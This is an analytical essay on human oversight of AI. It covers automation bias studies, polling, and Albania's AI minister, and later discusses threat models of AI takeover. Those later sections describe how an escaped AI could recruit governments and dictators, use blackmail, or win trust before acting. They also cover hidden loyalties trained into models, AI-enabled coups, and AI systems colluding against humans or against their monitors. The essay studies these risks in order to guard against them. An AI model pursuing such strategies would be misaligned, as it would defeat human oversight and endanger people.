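Public criticism has been less effective so far. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan,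 the company's chief science officer, had defended that decision to Time, saying such commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories include both safety researchers and people who favour faster AI development, which is an impressive range but makes it harder to tell what they want. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, though this does not make the criticism wrong. The statement did not stop the share sale, and its signatories had no power to inspect Anthropic's models. To check the company, they would need to persuade someone who has power over it, such as a regulator, a large customer or its new shareholders.

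## When officials and the public defer to AI systems

A regulator or a large customer can check an AI company only if its own staff still question the output of the company's models. Staff may stop questioning it without any threat or reward from the company. This deference is not bandwagoning, but a benefits ministry whose caseworkers approve every recommendation from a model may have no more control over that model than a ministry that gave up its inspection rights in exchange for a discount.

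### Three reasons to stop checking

People may stop checking a system because it is usually right, because checking takes too much time, or because nobody will blame them for following it. Suppose a caseworker can check the model's recommendation on a claim before approving it. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, q the probability that the caseworker would notice the mistake, L the cost of the mistake as the caseworker sees it, and c the cost of the check. The caseworker has a reason to check if

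p × q × L > c.

The table uses invented numbers and changes one of them at a time.

| Situation | p | q | L | c | Net value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 80% | €500 | €10 | +€10 |
| The model is more accurate | 2% | 80% | €500 | €10 | −€2 |
| Checking takes longer | 5% | 80% | €500 | €25 | −€5 |
| The caseworker escapes most of the blame | 5% | 80% | €50 | €10 | −€8 |
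| The caseworker has lost skill | 5% | 30% | €500 | €10 | −€2.50 |

It is sensible to defer to a more accurate model, or to skip a check that costs more than it saves. Deferring to avoid blame is different. The claimant still loses €500 when the model is wrong, so the check would still be worth making overall, even though it isn't worthwhile for the person who has to make it.

The formula also treats each claim separately. If the model's error rate rose from 2 to 10 percent after an update, checking would again be worthwhile, but a ministry that had stopped checking might not find out. The ministry therefore has a reason to keep checking a sample of claims even when most checks find no errors.

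### Experiments with wrong advice

Research on "automation bias", the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary information, began in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a later experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Other early studies found the opposite tendency. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

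Chatbots explain their answers fluently, which may make their mistakes more convincing. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments on how people respond to chatbots. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

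In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed it 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. People working alone answered 46 percent of questions correctly, compared with 71 percent for those with the chatbot when its answer was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong.

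The 80 percent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure. The same results also show why people defer. If participants behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. Most good models are easily more accurate than that on such questions, so a habit of deferring can improve people's average score and still lead them to wrong answers when the model fails.

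*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. In the second, where the AI's answers were all wrong and prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In a later experiment that measured confidence, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

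Film trivia is very different from government work, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that more advanced models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. But an official who says "I don't know" usually passes the case to a specialist or asks for more evidence. If AI makes officials less willing to say they don't know, it could weaken this safeguard, and counting overruled recommendations would not reveal the change.

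Both teams also tested whether rewarding accuracy would reduce deference. Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a correct answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one. People then asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still rarely declined to answer when AI was available (at most 8 percent of the time). Giving people a financial stake in being right therefore seems to reduce deference without eliminating it.

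The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Shaw and Nave's participants made more mistakes under a 30-second limit, but they followed wrong advice no more often than people with unlimited time (72 versus 75 percent). How hard an answer is to check may matter more than how much time people have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its answers are harder to verify, and that its explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

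### Doctors, judges and civil servants

Professionals know more than these participants and have more to lose from mistakes, but some still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

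Half of the first group's recommendations were sound, so the loss on the other cases was probably larger than 14 points. But the trial was small, and every doctor had access to AI, so we can't tell from it whether they would have done better without AI.

People do not always follow an algorithm's wrong advice. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* describes earlier experiments in which participants rejected an algorithm's advice when evidence contradicted it, but followed it more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Such selective deference is a different danger, because the algorithm then makes an existing prejudice look like a neutral judgement. Officials may also influence a chatbot's answer without realising it. AlgorithmWatch reports tests in which changing details in a request, such as the name of the minister who wanted the briefing, sometimes reversed the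 policy a chatbot recommended as "based on the best available evidence".

Judges have started using AI too. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four did so daily or weekly. Only 112 of the 502 judges sampled replied, so the figures for all federal judges could be quite different.

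In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff members had used AI to draft rulings that contained serious errors. Lawyers in the cases had spotted the mistakes. Some people then called for bans on AI in judges' offices, which supporters of the technology described as an overreaction in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Courts have an advantage in catching such errors because the losing side has a strong reason to read a ruling closely. Someone whom a benefits ministry refuses has the same reason to look for mistakes, but often has no lawyer.

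### When relying on AI improved results

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. They randomly gave most of the judges access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani rulings and laws, and most of those judges also received training on how to use it. At the typical level of participation, a district's courts resolved about 6.3 percent more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the extra speed did not come from careless decisions. But appeals are an imperfect measure, because litigants may not notice an error or be able to afford a challenge.

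The judges still made every decision. Their training taught them to verify the chatbot's answers, and JudgeGPT linked its claims to the original rulings so that they could. The training also steered them away from open-ended legal questions and towards tasks such as improving a draft, where a judge can quickly see whether the result is good. This probably did more to keep judges checking than a general warning would have, because it made each check easier.

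The Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening also kept radiologists reading every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard group. In the AI group, an AI system rated the risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut reading work by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

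This is consistent with the experiment in which radiologists followed bad suggestions, because people can defer too readily to an AI system and still do better with it than without it. In that experiment, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, far more than one would expect from a system good enough for a national screening programme.

Doctors may struggle to check AI systems that diagnose more accurately than they do. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the MAI-DxO system and general doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and doctors with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. The researchers could check the answers because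 they already knew the correct diagnoses, but a doctor treating a new patient does not.

If a doctor and the system make unrelated mistakes at the rates for emergency cases, the system will be right in about 82 percent of the disagreements where one of them is right. A doctor who always trusted their own judgement would therefore replace far more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. A hospital would then do better to test the system on cases with known answers, track patients' outcomes, and stop using it if results get worse. Doctors would still need to speak up when they see something the system could not have known.

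Doctors do not necessarily copy an AI system they can use. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who did not. The doctors may have exercised independent judgement, or the chatbot may have added little to what they would have written anyway.

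### How the skill to check wears away

Each time a caseworker accepts a recommendation without forming a view first, they lose a chance to practise and to find out whether they would have been right. Over time they become less likely to notice an error, which lowers q in the formula and makes the next check seem even less worthwhile. Managers then see fewer reported errors and may conclude that the model has improved. If they cut the time allowed for checking, new staff may never learn to assess a claim.

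The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors, so changes in workload or patients could explain part of the decline.

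*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem among students, who spent less time on mathematics problems when they used generative AI and retained less knowledge. The study contrasts generative AI with calculators and spreadsheets, which do a narrow step and leave the student to work out how to solve the problem. By that reasoning, a model that adds up a claimant's income should damage a caseworker's skill less than one that recommends whether to pay.

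Practice without AI could slow the loss of skill. A ministry could ask caseworkers to decide a few claims before they see the model's answers, then compare their decisions with the model's. This would also help the ministry estimate how often the model and the caseworkers make mistakes.

### What the public wants and what people do

Most Americans say in surveys that they want people to stay in charge of AI. The research centre AP-NORC polled 2,140 US adults in late September and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence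 is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

Yet many of the same people use AI regularly. In July 2025, AP-NORC found that 60 percent of US adults used it to search for information at least some of the time. A person can worry about where AI is heading and still trust it to explain a tax form, and one person giving up a useful tool would not noticeably slow the industry. People also receive AI advice without asking for it. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed AI answers automatically, as search engines now often do, 1 percent of participants' responses were "I don't know", compared with 35 percent without AI.

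General distrust of AI may therefore do little to stop people from accepting a wrong answer when they read one. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI less were better at rejecting its mistakes, but they asked about trust in AI's answers, whereas the polls mostly asked about how fast AI is developing, its risks and who controls it.

Voters are more cautious about using AI in politics. In Labow's poll, 21 percent had used or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. But distrust of politicians could make AI look like an attractive replacement. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2021) found that 51 percent of people in 11 European countries favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Support reached 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent in Britain were opposed.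 The survey is weak evidence that people would accept a real algorithm's decisions, because it predates ChatGPT and people can approve of a hypothetical algorithm mainly to express frustration with their representatives.

That frustration also makes it harder to turn public concern into checks on AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said they trusted neither main party to handle AI well, and those who chose a party split almost evenly. Politicians have little reason to fear losing votes over AI if voters think the other party would be no better.

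### An AI minister and two school bans

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement, which he presented as a way to fight corruption. Diella began as a chatbot that the National Agency for Information Society built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

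A year later, investigators were examining whether people at that agency had helped rig public tenders (ABC Color, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA*, 2026). Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for the scheme. The investigation does not show that Diella was involved or that its creators meant it to hide anything. Rama still defended the project at the United Nations in September 2026, saying it would make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

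Diella's title does not show how many tenders, if any, the system has decided by itself, and people still controlled it after the appointment. The presidential decree of September 2025 made Rama responsible for creating and running it, and the agency could change how it worked. If a company loses a contract on Diella's recommendation, people still shaped that decision, but the company may find it harder to discover who they were. Hasanaliaj (2026) asks in *Albania's AI Turn* who is in charge when algorithms shape the government's decisions. If nobody can answer that about a particular tender, officials can blame the machine, which is the third reason to defer.

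Other public bodies have refused to give AI a role, including the two largest US school districts, which restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The districts showed that a large institution can still restrict a popular technology, though students can use it at home.

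The research gives some support for limits but no clear support for a complete ban. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers, covered in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Younger children have the most left to learn in basic skills, so New York's age limit fits this evidence better than a moratorium for everyone. A temporary pause could still be reasonable if Los Angeles takes that time to find out which uses help.

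### The argument over ceding decisions

In November 2026 several AI leaders argued over whether people should ever hand decisions about society to superintelligent AI. Mills reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human control without naming Anthropic, warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

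Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

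The denial and the original report can both be accurate, because Mills described the views of some employees and Amodei described his own. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story. Everyone involved had a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than a week, and Wang and Altman work for its competitors.

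Amodei mainly distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it complete tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he called more independence for AI "clearly desirable in many cases" when it drives cars, designs cancer drugs or writes software. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI developing more powerful systems by itself.

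The distinction is clear for a car but much less clear for a benefits ministry. Sorting one claim is a task, but a model that sorts every claim in the country largely determines who receives help. This can happen without anyone deciding to hand over government, which is why some researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence through many individually reasonable steps. Whether the ministry still governs depends on whether its officials can understand the pattern of the model's decisions, change the rules it applies, and reverse its mistakes.

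AI companies face the same difficulty. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code in September and was speeding up the development of the next model. Writing code is a task by Amodei's definition, but this code helps produce the systems that other institutions will have to check. If Anthropic's engineers approve it as readily as Shaw and Nave's participants accepted a chatbot's answers, the engineers will remain formally in charge of changes they haven't judged themselves.

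## Whether an AI or a leader using AI to seize power would find human allies

An AI system that escaped human control might end up above all states, as Rendall and colleagues warn, but it would probably need human help to get there. Unless it had capable robots, people would have to run the power stations and repair the data centres it depended on. A president or general who used AI to seize power would normally need soldiers and officials too. Either attempt could fail if enough people refused to help.

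No AI system has tried to take over a country, so the arguments rest on theory and historical comparison. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

### What an AI system could offer

Rendall and colleagues mention researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI system could send copies of its code to foreign governments, along with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. Its best choices would be governments "who have little to lose and a lot to gain". Schweller would call most of these jackals or wolves. Steven David's work suggests another group, rulers who fear a coup or rebellion more than a dangerous patron.

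Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also expect an AI system to approach people at the top of hierarchies, because whoever persuades a dictator gains influence over everyone who obeys the dictator. The AI could offer these leaders technology or political advantages in return for their help. It might also pay people and companies for particular tasks, or blackmail them. A few people would help without a reward, because they already want machines smarter than humans to replace humanity.

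Many helpers might not know whom they were working for. A technician who installs servers for a company that an AI system secretly controls has not bandwagoned with the AI, because the technician never chose a side. Checking who pays for large amounts of computing would do more to prevent this kind of help than appealing to loyalty.

Recruiting people who know what they are helping with is riskier. If each of 20 people independently had a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of them did. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI system could lower this risk by winning people's trust before asking for anything. The authorities also might not believe the first report.

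### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, compares a takeover by AI to the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage, and later allied with some Inca generals to capture Cuzco.

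Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, concludes that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes defeat a much larger one by exploiting divisions within the larger force. He suggests that a conflict over AI might be fought between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers could end up really ruling the winning side.

Matthew Barnett objected that European diseases, especially smallpox, did more than technology or cunning to defeat the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. His third case supports him to some extent, because Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with local help but without a plague. Disease also cannot explain why Cortés's most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, joined him in September 1519, months before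 smallpox reached Mexico.

Tlaxcala was independent, though the essay describes it as a city thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs. The Aztecs had surrounded it and largely cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for about two weeks before allying with them. The historian Ross Hassig argues in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* that they saw a chance to win their own war, because Spanish guns and horses could break up enemy formations for Tlaxcalan soldiers to attack. But one of their commanders, Xicotencatl the Younger, distrusted the alliance, and Cortés had him hanged in 1521.

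The surviving accounts of the Tlaxcalans' motives are not neutral. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war. The Tlaxcalans later asked the Spanish crown for privileges as loyal allies, and the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a history they painted around 1552, leaves out their early battles against Cortés. But their long conflict with the Aztecs is well established and gave them an obvious reason to want help.

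The Tlaxcalans' alliance with the Spanish against the Aztecs counts as balancing under Walt's definition, because the Aztecs were the most threatening power nearby. Kaufman and colleagues define bandwagoning in a way that covers the same alliance, since the Tlaxcalans joined a future hegemon, as Ahaz of Judah did with Assyria. A government losing a war could likewise ally with an AI system if it feared its human enemy more.

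The comparison is a weaker guide to what would happen to the allies afterwards. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards broke their treaties and betrayed their allies. Tlaxcala came under Spanish rule, and epidemics killed most of its people, but it kept its local government and some of the privileges it asked for. The Spaniards needed people to farm, mine and pay tribute, so they had a reason to keep their subjects alive and work through local rulers. An AI system that could replace human workers might have no such reason. Governments have also read many warnings about powerful AI, whereas the Tlaxcalans had never heard of Spain.

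### Why people and AI systems might fail to make a deal

An AI system that openly sought control would threaten every government at once. Walt's theory predicts that governments would unite against it if they recognised the danger in time and were still strong enough to resist. Any government tempted to side with it would have to judge whether the AI would keep its promises.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Goldstein applies political scientist James Fearon's standard model of bargaining to conflicts between people and AI systems with different goals. He considers only systems roughly as powerful as humanity, because a vastly stronger system would have little need to bargain. In the model, two sides have resources worth 1 to divide, and they can either agree on a division or fight a war that destroys a share, d, and gives the winner the rest.

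Let p be the AI side's chance of winning. It can expect p(1 − d) from a war, and the human side can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). The AI side will accept any share, x, that is at least as good as fighting. The human side will accept if the remainder, 1 − x, is at least as good as fighting for it. Both prefer a deal to war if

p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ p(1 − d) + d.

(Goldstein gives a different upper limit, (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the share the human side expects from war, not the most it would concede.) The range of deals both sides would accept is as wide as the share that war would destroy. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, each expects 40 percent from fighting, so both would accept any deal that gives the AI side between 40 and 60 percent.

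#### Hidden information

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, while the human side puts the AI side's chance at 40 percent. The AI side now demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the resources. The human side expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.52. No deal is acceptable to both, even though war would destroy a fifth of the resources. With these losses, bargaining breaks down whenever the AI side's estimate of its own chance exceeds the human side's estimate of that chance by more than 25 percentage points.

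Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. A test score cannot be converted into a chance of winning a war, and people and AI systems have never fought a war we could learn from. People may also assume that a machine could never beat them.

Each side could try to correct the other's estimate by revealing what it can do. But an AI system that disclosed a way into a military network would lose that access once people fixed the flaw. A weak system would also have a reason to bluff, so people might not believe a strong one even if it told the truth.

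#### Shifting power

A deal can fail even when both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, because one side may be about to become much stronger. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 1 per decade for two decades. The AI side has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now and would have a 90 percent chance in the second decade. A war now would decide who gets the resources in both decades and destroy 20 percent of them.

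- If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12.
- If they wait, the best they can get in the first decade is everything, or 1.
- In the second decade, the AI side needs to offer them only what they would expect from fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.08 to people, and they do better by fighting immediately. Both sides would prefer an agreement in which the AI side took nothing in the first decade and left people 20 percent in the second. People would then get 1.2, and the AI side would get 0.8, compared with the 0.48 it could expect from an early war. But people know that the AI side could break the agreement once it was stronger.

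Power could shift quickly if AI abilities jump suddenly or AI systems improve themselves. Goldstein notes that some concessions would themselves cause such a shift. A system allowed to improve itself a little would be a little stronger in the next negotiation, and one that accepted an off switch would be weaker. Rendall and colleagues describe the resulting danger as a security dilemma, in which each side may attack first because it fears the other will, even though both would rather cooperate.

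A human faction that joined an AI system could bargain while the system needed its soldiers or factories, but the system would have less reason to keep its promises once it could manage without them. Bengio and colleagues expect a self-preserving system to keep a deal only until it can take over. The faction could reduce the risk by demanding its reward in advance, such as a new weapon or a cure for a disease. That would make the offer more tempting, but it would not protect the faction afterwards.

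#### Keeping a war limited

If bargaining fails, the two sides may also struggle to limit the fighting. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side that thinks its enemy will show restraint with probability q can expect 0.4q from restraint and 0.1 + 0.2q from total war, so restraint is better only if q is above 50 percent.

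Human enemies can build this confidence through conventions that protect both sides, such as sparing each other's civilians. An AI system may have no civilians of its own to protect, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. But an AI system with human allies would have cities and civilians on its side, so these conventions might work better than they would in a war between people and machines alone.

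### Offering AI systems lawful gains

Goldstein proposes several ways to make agreement more likely. Better tests of AI capabilities would reduce disagreement about who would win, and limits on how fast AI improves would reduce the fear of future betrayal. He also suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they could gain from trade, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. A system that could get what it wanted legally would have less need to recruit a dictator.

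This might help with systems whose goals require things people can supply. But property and trade could also make a system stronger, worsening the shift in power that makes its promises unreliable. Political rights are also a problem because one system can run as thousands of copies, and giving each copy a vote would let the system outvote people. A government could limit what AI systems may own and refuse to count copies separately, but it would have to be able to enforce those rules against systems that might try to change them.

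### Seizing power without followers

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need.

Suppose a government can function as long as 80 percent of its work gets done. Without AI, a leader who has seized power fails if more than 20 percent of the staff refuse to work. If AI systems can do 70 percent of the work, the leader needs people for only another 10 percent. If they can do 80 percent, the entire staff can refuse without stopping the government. The same reasoning applies to soldiers if drones and robots can replace them.

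In Naunihal Singh's account of coups, officers join the side they expect others to join. A leader with sole control of the weapons would not need officers to join. Well before any leader has that control, AI might lead more officials to join, because those who believe they can be replaced may see no point in refusing.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that developers or officials could secretly train an AI system to serve one person while it appeared to obey the law. They add that if AI systems did most of the research at an AI company, its chief executive could order them to build the same hidden loyalty into each new generation, including systems later sold to the armed forces. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until a particular trigger appears, although that is much simpler than planning a coup.

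A few people might also get exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or find weaknesses in a constitution. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

#### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, protect the models from tampering, share advanced capabilities with several institutions, and have independent groups test for hidden loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Legislatures would also need technical experts who can oversee AI projects.

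A leader who wants unchecked power could remove these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept this risk but argue that no single person could remove some of them, such as limits that a supplier enforces technically. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives reason to doubt that such limits would be enough, because the government could turn to OpenAI instead. A supplier's limits are a weak safeguard if the government can find another supplier without them, so they would work better if the law required every supplier to impose them.

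Some safeguards also conflict with each other. Sharing capabilities with more institutions makes exclusive control harder, but it gives hackers and disloyal insiders more places to attack. A government that fears a coup by its opponents may put its own loyalists in charge of AI projects, which would make a coup by the government easier.

A more troubling objection is that preventing a human coup could do more harm than good if the coup would end the race that makes AI unsafe and would be much less harmful than a takeover by an AI system. But a coup in one country would not end competition with others. The person behind it would also have to give AI systems great power while removing the people who could check them. If those systems had goals of their own, the new ruler might only appear to be in charge, like the rulers with AI advisers that Kokotajlo imagined. Audits for hidden loyalties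 and tighter security would reduce the risk of both human and AI takeovers.

### Whether AI systems would side with each other

People might still resist one AI system with the help of others. If several systems have different goals, people could try to play them off against each other, for example by having each report any plot by the rest. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail even if the systems had no loyalty to one another. AI systems could negotiate with each other much faster than with people, so they would have more chances to make a better offer than people can.

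A small example shows why speed could matter. Suppose two AI systems and a human government are dividing 12 units of resources, and any two of them can overpower the third. The systems agree to take 6 each. The government then offers one of them 7 and keeps 5 for itself. The abandoned system then offers the government 6. Whoever is left out can always make one of the others a better offer, so the outcome may depend on who can make offers fastest.

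Who allies with whom also depends on whose promises are believable. The two AI systems might cheat each other after defeating the government. The essay suggests they could avoid this by inspecting each other's code or jointly building a new system that pursues a mix of their goals. People could not check such a system well enough to join the agreement. But nobody has shown that two advanced AI systems could verify each other's goals, and their developers cannot yet reliably verify those goals either.

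The essay also compares the AI systems to rival colonial powers that cooperate against a local people. Readers replied that colonial powers often fought each other, and that some local peoples did better than others by choosing the right side. There are historical examples of both cooperation and conflict. European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where no Africans were represented. But Britain and France fought each other in North America during the Seven Years' War, and each had Native American allies.

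Another reply was that AI systems and people could be natural allies if their goals partly matched. An engineer objected that a company can deny AI systems the chance to conspire by giving a model one narrow request at a time and erasing its memory afterwards. That would make plotting much harder, but it would also rule out many useful jobs, such as managing a project for several weeks.

Goldstein suggests building AI systems with different designs to make it harder for them to coordinate. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of 20 people who fail to overpower a man with six bullets because they cannot agree to rush him together. Copies of one model would probably coordinate more easily, since they are more likely to share goals and to predict what the others will do. If a government used one supplier's model both to run its weapons and to monitor them, the monitoring copies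 could cooperate with the copies they were meant to check.

Even reliable AI allies would not protect people from every attack. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a hostile system that secretly prepares and releases a deadly virus. Friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still need months or years to test it, manufacture it and give it to everyone.

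## What keeps oversight working after an institution has joined

An institution that has joined a stronger power may still be able to restrain it. The benefits ministry could depend completely on its AI supplier and still keep a right of inspection, which the supplier respects because it wants a willing customer. Two theories of international relations explain why a leading state might accept such limits. Both assume that the leader still needs something from its followers, and AI could remove that need.

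### Leaders that bind themselves

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) argues that the winner of a major war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or turn its advantage into an order they accept. Weaker states fear the first two, so a winner that wants a lasting order has to reassure them. It does this by joining institutions whose rules limit how it can use its power, and in return the weaker states commit to arrangements that suit it. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

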